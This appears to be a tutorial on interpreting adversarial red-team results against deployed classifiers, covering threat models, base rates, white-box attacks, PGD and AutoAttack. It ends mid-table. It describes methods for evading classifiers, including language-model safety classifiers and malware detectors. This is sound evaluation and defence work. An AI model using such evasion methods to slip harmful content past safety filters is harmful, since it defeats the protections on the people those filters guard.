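# Interpreting adversarial red-team results against deployed machine learning classifiers

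## What a red-team result on a classifier measures

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category. Online shops use classifiers to keep out banned goods, mail services use them to catch phishing, and security firms use them to detect malware. Companies that offer language models use safety classifiers to block harmful requests or harmful answers. A red team plays the part of people who want a classifier to fail. It attacks the classifier by looking for adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered so that the classifier gets them wrong while they still serve the attacker's aim. For example, a seller might alter a photograph of a banned knife so that the classifier passes it as kitchenware but a buyer can still see the knife.

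The red team reports a result, such as a 95% success rate. Interpreting it takes some care because definitions vary between papers more than one might expect.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system flags every input that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the operator. A false positive is a harmless input that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. Lowering the threshold gives fewer false negatives but more false positives. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes account screening at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, where a false positive penalises an innocent user and a false negative leaves a hazard in place. Business strategy there changes often, so operators want to move the threshold without retraining the model.

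A detection rate means little without the matching false-positive rate, because both depend on the chosen threshold. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their safety classifier, Iris, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model prompted to do the same job. At default settings the two nearly tied on harmful requests, with 88.8% against 88.5% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items caught. When the researchers set each threshold so that the model flagged at most 5% of safe items, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The scores of reasoning models tend to cluster near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold loses many correct detections along with the false alarms.

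A score of 0.8 also does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) warns against reading scores this way unless someone has checked them against outcomes. The threshold matters more directly to a red team, because pushing a score below 0.2 is harder than pushing it below 0.5. An attack result therefore holds for the threshold at which the team ran the test.

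Take an invented marketplace that screens 10 million listings a month, of which 10,000 offer banned goods. Its image classifier misses 5% of the banned listings and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (Real shops do something similar. The e-commerce system in *Image Matters* (2019) checked hundreds of thousands of images a day, removed high-confidence flags automatically and sent low-confidence ones to human reviewers.) A month at the marketplace, with no attack, looks like this:

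| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Permitted | 9,990 | 9,980,010 | 9,990,000 |
| All listings | 19,490 | 9,980,510 | 10,000,000 |

Of 19,490 flags, 9,500 are right, which is about 49%. That share is the classifier's precision. It looks poor for a system with error rates of 5% and 0.1%, and the cause is the rarity of banned goods. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula. If π is the share of harmful inputs, TPR the share of those that the classifier catches and FPR the share of harmless inputs that it flags, then

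precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

With π = 0.001, TPR = 0.95 and FPR = 0.001, the result is again 49%. Ignoring this effect is a common mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, illustrate it with a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. If harmless events outnumber attacks by a hundred to one, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. In the GitHub study, 88% of the alerts from a detector of flawed workflow files were correct on a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad cases. The study calculates that about 46% would be correct if only one case in ten were bad.

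Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that flagged nothing would be more accurate than the marketplace classifier. It would make 10,000 mistakes a month, compared with the classifier's 10,490.

### The threat model

A red team needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker it is imitating wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, uses the same headings and adds the stage at which the attack happens, since some attackers tamper with the training data before the classifier is deployed. The attacks discussed here target a classifier that has already been trained.

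Which errors count depends on the attacker's goal. A seller of banned goods wants a banned listing to pass and gains nothing when a permitted one is flagged. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that a defender against malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. A seller trying to get a rival's permitted listings taken down would want the opposite error, and testing for that would require a different set of images.

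Capability is the range of changes the attacker can make. Research on images usually sets a limit ε on the size of the change. A common limit allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Without some limit the test is meaningless, because the attacker could replace the knife with a teapot, and the classifier would be right to pass it. But limiting the size of the change is only a stand-in for the real requirement, which is that the altered input still serves the attacker's purpose. Altered malware must still work, however many bytes the attacker changes, and an altered product photograph must still help sell the product.

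The success rate depends so strongly on the limit that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) cautions against drawing general conclusions from a single value of ε. Another approach is to measure how large a change the attacker needs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the smallest distortion, averaged over pixels, at which 90% of attacks succeeded. For one of their undefended classifiers, this distortion fell about tenfold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. A robustness figure measured on thumbnails may therefore be too high for a classifier that has to screen full-size photographs.

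White-box and black-box attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters and its gradients, which show how the output changes when any one pixel changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like a seller who uploads a listing and waits to see whether it stays up. Terms for the cases in between vary somewhat. Carlini and colleagues speak of degrees of black-box access, while Vassilev and colleagues call these cases gray-box, for instance when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Few real sellers have white-box access, and red teams use it mainly to find out how the classifier performs in the worst case.

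Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate.

### Ordinary risk and adversarial risk

Two formulas separate what an ordinary test measures from what a red team is after. The first is ordinary risk:

E[L(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is its true category, f is the classifier, and L is the loss, a number for how bad a mistake is. E is the average over inputs as they normally arrive, so ordinary risk is the classifier's average loss on those inputs. With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ordinary risk is the error rate, which is 5% for the marketplace's banned listings.

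Adversarial risk puts an attacker inside the average:

E[max over allowed changes d of L(f(x + d), y)]

For each input, the attacker tries every change d that the threat model allows and keeps the most damaging one. Adversarial risk is the average loss on the inputs altered this way. (Adding d to x suits images. For a program or an email, x + d means "x after a permitted edit".) With the same simple loss, adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change makes the classifier wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attacker has altered them within the limits. The attacker is always allowed to leave an input unchanged, so adversarial risk can never be lower than ordinary risk.

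Adversarial risk is an average over inputs, even though its formula contains a "max". *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) takes the example of a model with 90% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255 and points out that this figure gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. A far smaller change might be enough to get some of them misclassified, and a seller with several photographs of the same knife can upload whichever is easiest to attack. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) also define a stricter measure, the worst loss over all possible inputs, and adversarial risk is a lower bound on it.

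### What a failed attack leaves open

Computing the "max" exactly is usually impossible, because even a small photograph has far too many allowed changes to try. A red team instead uses an attack, a procedure that looks for a damaging change and may or may not find one. Interpreting the result depends on an asymmetry between success and failure. If the attack succeeds on an image, it proves that an allowed change can fool the classifier on that image. A failed attack doesn't rule out such a change, since a different method, or the same one with more steps, might have found one.

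Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack may still be discovered. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make this point in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, where they define true robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no damaging change exists within the limit. Stronger attacks give a tighter bound, as *RobustBlack* (2024) also notes.

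The gap can be very large. Uesato and colleagues took five published defences for image classifiers and, without changing them, attacked them again with better methods. Robust accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% for one defence on small images, from 75% to 0% for another that cleaned up each image before classifying it, and from 36% to under 1% for a third. The only defence for which they reported no large drop was a model trained on attacked images, which had earlier scored 47%. These results date from 2018 and the standard attacks are stronger now, but accuracy measured under attack is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

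Random testing does not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker searching for it might find it quickly. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, which no list of failed attacks can prove.

A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy by showing that no change within a given limit fools the classifier on a given input. Such proofs are useful, but they cover only the inputs that someone has checked, and Carlini and colleagues found that proof methods often required too much computation for networks of even modest size.

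The upper bound on robust accuracy is guaranteed only if each success is genuine, meaning that the change stayed within the limits and the altered image still shows the banned item. Counting even a few ruined photographs as successes may push the measured robust accuracy below the true one. The bound also applies only to the threat model tested. A low robust accuracy under white-box attack shows what an attacker with full access could do to these images, but a seller who sees only whether a listing stays up may manage much less.

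### Counting the marketplace result

Suppose the marketplace's red team takes 1,000 images of banned goods and gets full access to the classifier. The classifier already misses 50 of them without any attack. The team attacks the other 950 and evades the classifier on 900. Three figures follow:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, over images first caught | 900 / 950 | 94.7% |
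| Miss rate under attack, over all images | (50 + 900) / 1,000 | 95% |
| Robust accuracy, over all images | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |

The 50 images that the classifier got wrong from the start are different from the 50 that survived the attack. A better attack might make the classifier get some or all of those survivors wrong, so the measured 5% is an upper bound, and true robust accuracy on this set is between 0 and 5%.

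Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give robust accuracy as accuracy before the attack times one minus the attack success rate, here 0.95 × (1 − 0.947), or 5%. This holds only if the success rate excludes images the classifier had already misclassified, which is how they and the benchmark in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calculate it. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, divide by all samples instead. By that method, the marketplace's 94.7% success rate becomes 90% if one counts only the images that the attack caused the classifier to misclassify, or 95% if one also counts those it had already misclassified.

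The five-point difference hardly matters when nearly everything gets through, but the choice of denominator matters more when comparing classifiers. Suppose two other classifiers each face the same 1,000 banned images. The first catches 950 before the attack and misses 475 of those under attack; the second catches 600 and then misses 300. Measured over the images initially caught, the attack success rate is 50% for both. Measured over all images, it is 47.5% for the first and 30% for the second, so the second looks more robust even though it stops only 300 banned images under attack and the first stops 475. *RobustBlack* prefers the attack success rate for comparing models because robust accuracy mixes a model's initial performance with its resistance to attack. That is a fair reason, but the success rate alone would not show the 350 extra images that the second classifier misses before any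 attack. A reader who has the raw counts (for the earlier classifier, 950 caught, 900 of those evaded, 1,000 in all) can calculate all of these rates.

The reported accuracy also depends on which images are counted. The marketplace's 5% covers only banned goods, which fits an attacker who is a seller trying to get banned goods through. If the team had added 1,000 permitted images without attacking them, and the classifier had labeled 999 correctly, the team could have reported 52% accuracy (1,049 of 2,000 images) against the same attack.

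## Stating the claim that the test is meant to settle

The marketplace's red team found a 95% miss rate, but the marketplace may have wanted to know something else, such as how many sellers will get knives past the classifier next month. A red team can avoid this mismatch by writing down the claim it is testing before it runs any attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The written claim also limits what counts as a refutation. If the claim is that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, breaking it with larger changes is useful to know but does not refute the claim.

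### The choices to make

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* calls an attack untargeted if any wrong answer counts as a success, and targeted if only a particular wrong answer does. If the marketplace classifier sorted goods into many categories, an untargeted test would count a knife mistaken for a firearm as a success, even though the marketplace would still remove the listing.

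The attacker's access determines which attacks are feasible. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences for language models, therefore distinguishes an attacker who sees the model's scores from one with complete knowledge. The team also has to say what the attacker may change and which component is under attack. The marketplace could test the image classifier alone, or the whole upload process, including photo resizing and human review.

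The last choice is the attacker's budget of computing and queries (inputs sent to the classifier), which need different treatment. Carlini and colleagues think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a white-box attack but not 1,000, so a tight limit on computing mostly weakens the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* assumes ample computing power because it aims to find out whether a defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break. Queries differ because the defender can limit them. Black-box attacks sometimes take more than 100,000 queries, so a shop that suspends sellers after a few banned uploads makes such an attack much harder.

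### Three reasons to test

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing robustness, and each calls for a different test.

One purpose of an adversarial test is to help defend against people who will attack the system. Such a test should copy a plausible attacker, including their motive. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people stand to gain money by confusing a self-driving car, although altered road signs are a popular example in this research. If a spam detector's operator keeps the model private, the test should not give the attacker direct access to it. Ideally, the test would also measure success in the attacker's terms. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, mentions only one that did so, by counting the money a bank lost.

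Another reason to run an adversarial test is to find out how badly an algorithm can fail, whatever the cause. The attacker here is only a search method, so it gets full access and needs no motive. If a thorough search finds no failure, one is unlikely to occur by chance. This applies only to the kinds of variation included in the search, so a search over small pixel changes gives little information about how the algorithm handles knives photographed in poor light.

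The remaining reason is to measure progress towards human-level ability. Image classifiers do nearly as well as people on many ordinary tests, but small alterations to the images can reduce their accuracy to chance. A test of progress needs the same images and the same limits on alterations for each model, and a human score for comparison. Researchers should measure the human score rather than assume it is perfect, because some adversarial images also seem to fool people who see them only briefly.

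### For and against white-box access

The usual argument for white-box testing is that secrets can leak. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, designers should assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A trained model's parameters fit this description poorly because replacing them means training another model.

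Models do leak. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), though critics of white-box testing, describe a misconfigured server at the facial-recognition company Clearview AI that exposed source code and credentials, enough for an attacker to download model information. Other developers publish their models. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) assumes full access to safety classifiers such as Llama-Guard-3-Vision, a realistic assumption because anyone can download them.

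White-box testing can also save work. A classifier that withstands an attacker with full access should also withstand one with less, so one white-box test can replace many tests with weaker attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses this argument for detectors of network intrusions. It assumes white-box access because that is the harsher condition, but acknowledges that such access is highly unrealistic, since outsiders cannot even query these detectors.

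One objection is that the test may assume capabilities that no real attacker has. Eykholt and colleagues examine a published attack in which a nurse or doctor looks up a patient's record without permission and hides this from a classifier that screens access logs. The attacker needs the hospital's model, which the IT staff would normally control, and anyone with their help could bypass the classifier altogether. The attacker also needs to know who else looked at which records. Eykholt and colleagues put 30% of a week's log at 24,749 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems. It instead studies transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares an input against a substitute model and hopes that it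 also works on the target.

The choice of access can change the result completely. Eykholt and colleagues tested two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with the same limit of 8/255 for both attacks:

| Training | No attack | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 42.67% | 2.25% |
| On attacked images | 82.60% | 81.32% | 51.59% |

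The classifier trained on attacked images lost about one point of accuracy to the black-box attack and 31 points to the white-box attack. An operator who is sure that the model will stay private might care mainly about the black-box result, although a black-box attacker with more queries could cause a larger loss.

The argument about saving work therefore applies only when the classifier passes. If it fails, someone has to run the weaker attack as well.

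### Small pixel changes and real attackers

Research that limits the size of pixel changes usually also gives the attacker a randomly chosen image to start from. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers and argued that they match hardly any real security problem. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

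| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything with the required content or function | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

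People watching a pirated boxing match will tolerate a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The marketplace seller can likewise take a new photograph of the knife, as long as buyers can see what is for sale.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier makes an ordinary mistake. At the marketplace, 500 banned listings a month already get through this way. Many defences against small changes increase a model's ordinary mistakes, which leaves it more exposed to this attack.

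In their main experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for images of handwritten digits that nobody had broken under its own rules, which let each pixel change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They changed only the background, by any amount, so that the digits stayed legible, and the defence failed on every image. Drawing a randomly oriented line across the image also worked well, finding an error in a median of six queries without access to the model's parameters. White-box robustness therefore covers attackers with less access only if they make the same kinds of change.

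Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily and repeat them, and that designers should weight accuracy under attack by how often attackers are present. One defence broke even when an attacker was present 7.1% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues accept that small pixel changes are a very limited model of real threats. They defend the test as well defined and consider it almost certain that a classifier that fails it will also fail against more realistic attackers. This inference is plausible for photographs, where a seller can upload slightly altered pixels. It is weaker for programs and tables, where a small change to the numbers may not correspond to anything an attacker could produce.

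The small-change rules are still standard, and *Training-time Canaries* calls its version "established". *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* does give a practical reason for subtlety. Its attacker posts altered harmless images online so that a safety classifier will block the people who use them, and the images have to circulate without anyone noticing the tampering. But the people who use the images never see the originals, so the images only need to look normal, which is a looser requirement than looking identical to the originals.

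### Changes that the attacker can really make

Many classifiers work on measurements taken from an object, and altered measurements may not correspond to any real object. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests two attackers who both try to pass malware off as harmless. One has full access to the model and alters the numbers that the detector receives. The other has no access to the model's internals and must alter the Windows program itself while keeping it able to run.

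*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets four conditions for attacks on real objects. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to an analyst, and the change must survive any automatic processing before classification. For the marketplace, the last condition means an altered photograph must still fool the classifier after the site resizes and compresses it.

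Checking that altered malware still works requires running it and examining its behaviour. According to *DroidBreaker* (2026), many studies of Android malware checked only that the altered app could be repackaged or installed, which misses crashes and changed behaviour once it runs. In *PhantomCall* (2026), 147 of 1,706 altered samples (8.6%) failed a test that compared their behaviour with the original's. For two of the detectors, the main cause was that the alteration had moved data that the malware reads from fixed positions in its own file. A team that counted evasions without running the files would count these broken programs as successes. A test can also wrongly judge a working sample to be broken, because a program may behave differently from one run to the next. *Tarallo* (2025) therefore ran each original and each altered sample five times.

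Rows in a table have to be possible as well. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) distinguish rules about single fields from rules about relations between fields. In their example of a phishing page, a yes-or-no field cannot hold 0.5, and a page on which 100% of links are empty cannot also have 20% of its links lead to other sites. In bank records, a client the bank had never contacted before cannot have a known result from an earlier campaign.

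Software can learn such rules from data, but imperfectly. On the bank records, the 5,000 rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues selected accepted 88% of genuine rows and rejected 75% of impossible rows, which were built to break known rules. A set of 51,000 rules from an older method accepted 99% of genuine rows but rejected only 8% of the impossible ones. The researchers then tried to make the changes their attack suggested by hand on 11 real phishing pages. At best, about 55% of the pages evaded their classifier. In this test, using the learned rules did no better than changing as few fields as possible.

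Most studies do much less than this. Of the 53 studies in the review, 44 addressed in some way whether their changes were feasible, but only 28 enforced relations between fields and only 6 addressed whether an altered row still belonged to its original class.

### How impossible rows distort a result

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured the effect of such rows. They trained a classifier based on decision trees to recognise attacks in network records. Each record had four fields: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The classifier correctly labelled 99.3% of 1,000 test records.

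The researchers ran two black-box attacks designed for images, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, first as designed and then with a final step that rounded numbers and forced each category field to hold one valid value. They also ran A2PM, an attack that takes account of the valid values and combinations in tabular data. The table gives the share of predictions that each untargeted attack changed, before and after a discount for unrealistic rows:

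| Attack | Predictions changed | After discount |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, as designed | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump, valid fields | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack, as designed | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| Boundary Attack, valid fields | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Without the final step, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into fields that can hold only 0 or 1. The discount depends on the distance D between the original and altered rows and on a threshold T, here about 4.03. Rows within the threshold count in full. When D is more than twice T, the result is multiplied by

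T / (20(D − 1.5T)).

For HopSkipJump as designed, D was 147.22, so the factor is about 0.0014 and 81.8% falls to 0.12%. The formula's constants are a design choice, and a team could instead discard invalid rows and report how many remain.

Realistic limits did not make the classifier safe. A2PM respected the limits on each field and still changed more predictions than any other attack. On phishing data, attacks by Ben-Tov and colleagues succeeded 87.6% of the time under realistic limits. Attacks in an earlier study had succeeded at most 60% of the time under the same type of limits, and that study had concluded that such limits make attacks much harder. A low success rate under realistic limits may mean only that the attack was poorly suited to tabular data.

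Silva and colleagues also combine their results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The classifier scored 65 on average and 13 against the strongest attacks when the attacks were suited to tables. With the attacks as originally designed, it scored 83 on average and 73 against the strongest, which they present as an example of how the wrong test can make a model look robust. The 13 is more useful for security than the 65, because an attacker can choose the best method and the average includes an attack that never succeeded. The evidence comes from one classifier with four fields. The researchers leave further rules about relations between fields to future work, so some of the altered records may still describe connections that could not occur.

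### Four claims about the marketplace classifier

The marketplace could ask its red team to test any of these claims:

| Claim | Component and access | Permitted changes | What the team counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller with an ordinary account seldom gets banned goods onto the site | The whole upload process; the seller sees only whether a listing stays up, and has as many tries as the site allows | Any photograph in which buyers can recognise the goods | Banned items with at least one accepted listing |
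| If the model leaked, most banned goods would still fail to get past the classifier | The classifier and the image processing before it; full access | Any photograph in which buyers can recognise the goods | Banned items with at least one photograph that passes |
| No change of up to 8 steps per pixel hides a banned item that the classifier now catches | The classifier alone; full access | Up to 8 steps per pixel | Any success, since one is enough to refute the claim |
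| The new version is closer to human performance than the old one | Both versions; full access and equal effort on each | The same limits for both versions | Accuracy of both versions and of people, on banned and permitted goods |

If the 900 evasions in the earlier test all stayed within 8 steps per pixel, they refute the claim about small changes. They also refute the claim about a leak if the altered photographs still pass after resizing and compression and buyers can still recognise the goods. The claim about ordinary sellers remains open, because these sellers cannot compute the same changes but can photograph the knife again from another angle. To compare the two versions, the team would still have to attack the old one and show the altered images to people.

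## Running the white-box attack and checking that it was strong enough

Two of the marketplace's claims, about a leaked model and about small pixel changes, assume that the attacker has full access to the classifier. The red team needs a strong attack to test either claim. Weak attacks have misled even careful researchers, so much of the work is checking the attack itself.

### Projected gradient descent

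The usual starting point is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack image classifiers and to train sturdier ones. It repeats one small operation many times:

new x = Π(x + α · sign(∇L))

L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true category. If the classifier is sure that a photograph shows banned goods, p is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. The attack tries to raise it. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

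The gradient ∇L has one number for each pixel value, showing how fast the loss changes as that value increases. The attack keeps only the sign of each number and moves every pixel value up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then returns the image to the allowed set by moving any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 back into range.

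The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older attack that takes a single step of size ε. Carlini and colleagues warn against using it alone, because many defences stop it almost completely but still fail against other attacks.

### One step with numbers

Suppose a classifier looks at only two features of a photograph, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes a score

s = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.1

and turns it into a probability that the goods are banned, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). It flags the photograph if p is at least 0.5. The attacker starts with a banned item at (0.6, 0.4), may change each feature by at most ε = 0.1, and uses a step size of α = 0.08.

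At the start s = 0.5 and p = 0.622, so the classifier flags the item. The gradient of the loss is (p − 1) times the weights (4, −2), or (−1.51, 0.76). The first component is negative and the second is positive, so the attack lowers x₁ by 0.08 and raises x₂ by 0.08. Both features are still within 0.1 of their starting values, so the projection doesn't change them.

| | x₁ | x₂ | p | Loss | Result |
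|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.622 | 0.474 | Flagged |
| After one step | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.505 | 0.683 | Flagged |
| Second step, before projection | 0.44 | 0.56 | – | – | Outside the limit |
| Second step, after projection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.744 | Passed |

One step wasn't quite enough here, and a team that stopped there would have called the item robust.

With a linear classifier, it is easy to tell when an attack has found the worst case. No allowed change can lower the score by more than 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6, so the point (0.5, 0.5) is the worst case, and an item that starts with a score above 0.6 is provably safe from this attacker. A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, so an attack that follows it may fail even when a successful change exists.

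### Steps, restarts and when to stop

PGD therefore usually starts from a random point within the limits, and a thorough attack repeats it from several. Mądry and colleagues checked how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. That conjecture later proved too optimistic for many models.

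Stronger attacks lowered accuracy even in their own tests. A classifier of handwritten digits kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, another classifier scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Of these three figures, 45.8% is the tightest upper bound on the classifier's worst-case accuracy.

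Once the attack has fooled the classifier on an image, the team can stop working on that image, because one success is enough. It should continue on the others until extra effort no longer helps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. They find that white-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one published case needed a million. They also recommend about 10 random starting points.

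The doubling test can make a weak attack look strong enough. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss under ordinary PGD often levels off after a few steps, below what a better attack can reach. If more steps bring no gain, the attack may have finished or may be stuck, and the only way to tell is to run a different attack.

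### AutoAttack

A developer testing a new defence with PGD has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a bad choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. The choice of loss alone can make the attack fail. Multiplying all the numbers in the two-feature score by 1,000 leaves every decision the same, but it raises the starting score from 0.5 to 500, and a computer then rounds p to exactly 1. The gradient, (p − 1) times the weights, is then zero, so PGD never moves the input.

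Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with nearly this fault. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and a PGD-type attack using cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the same kind of attack far more effective.

Their remedy was a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the raw scores that the model later turns into probabilities. The loss is

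DLR = −(z_true − z_wrong) / (z_1 − z_3)

where z_true is the score of the true category, z_wrong the highest score of any other, and z_1 and z_3 the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 cancels out. The formula needs at least three categories, so a team attacking a classifier that only separates banned from permitted goods needs another loss. Pushing down the raw score s would do, because the signs of its gradient do not depend on the scale.

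Their version of the attack, Auto-PGD, also sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

AutoAttack combines these parts with two older methods, all with fixed settings:

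| Attack | How it searches | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient away from the true category | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | Follows the gradient towards one wrong category at a time | 100 steps for each of nine categories |
| FAB | Uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error | 100 steps for each of nine categories |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

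An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it, so the total can be higher than for the best single attack. If one attack evades the marketplace classifier on 880 images and another on 860, including 20 that the first missed, the classifier fails on 900. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting image by image.

The main reason for mixing methods is that each of them sometimes fails badly. These are the accuracies that three CIFAR-10 models kept:

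| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with very large scores | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-WTA (a defence described below) | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Model of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Any of the gradient attacks would have given nearly the right accuracy for the last model, but on the other two, a team that picked the wrong attack would have reported an accuracy at or near that of an unattacked model.

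Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers without adjusting it to any of them. For all but one model, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. For the exception, their figure was 0.03 points higher, and the model's developers had used an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. These results strongly support using a fixed test that anyone can run, though Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

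RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any evaluation has found so far. Where the two differ, the lower one is the better estimate of the model's robustness.

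### What a 2026 attack adds

AutoAttack is slow, and its gradient attacks still miss some images. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, traced part of the problem to cross-entropy. Raising the loss lowers the probability of the true category, but the attack succeeds only if some wrong category overtakes it. In their example, one altered image left the true category at 30% and spread the rest among the others, none of which had more than about 20%. That attack failed. Another version of the same image left the true category at 35% and gave a single wrong one 57%. It succeeded with a lower loss. (This cannot happen with only two categories, because the wrong one leads as soon as the true one falls below 50%.)

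SDM, short for Sequential Difference Maximization, first lowers the probability of the true category. It then works through the high-ranking categories, pushing them down in turn so that one wrong category can take the lead. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each attack got misclassified, within 8/255, for the same network trained in two ways:

| Attack | Training on PGD images | MART, a variant of that training |
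|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% |
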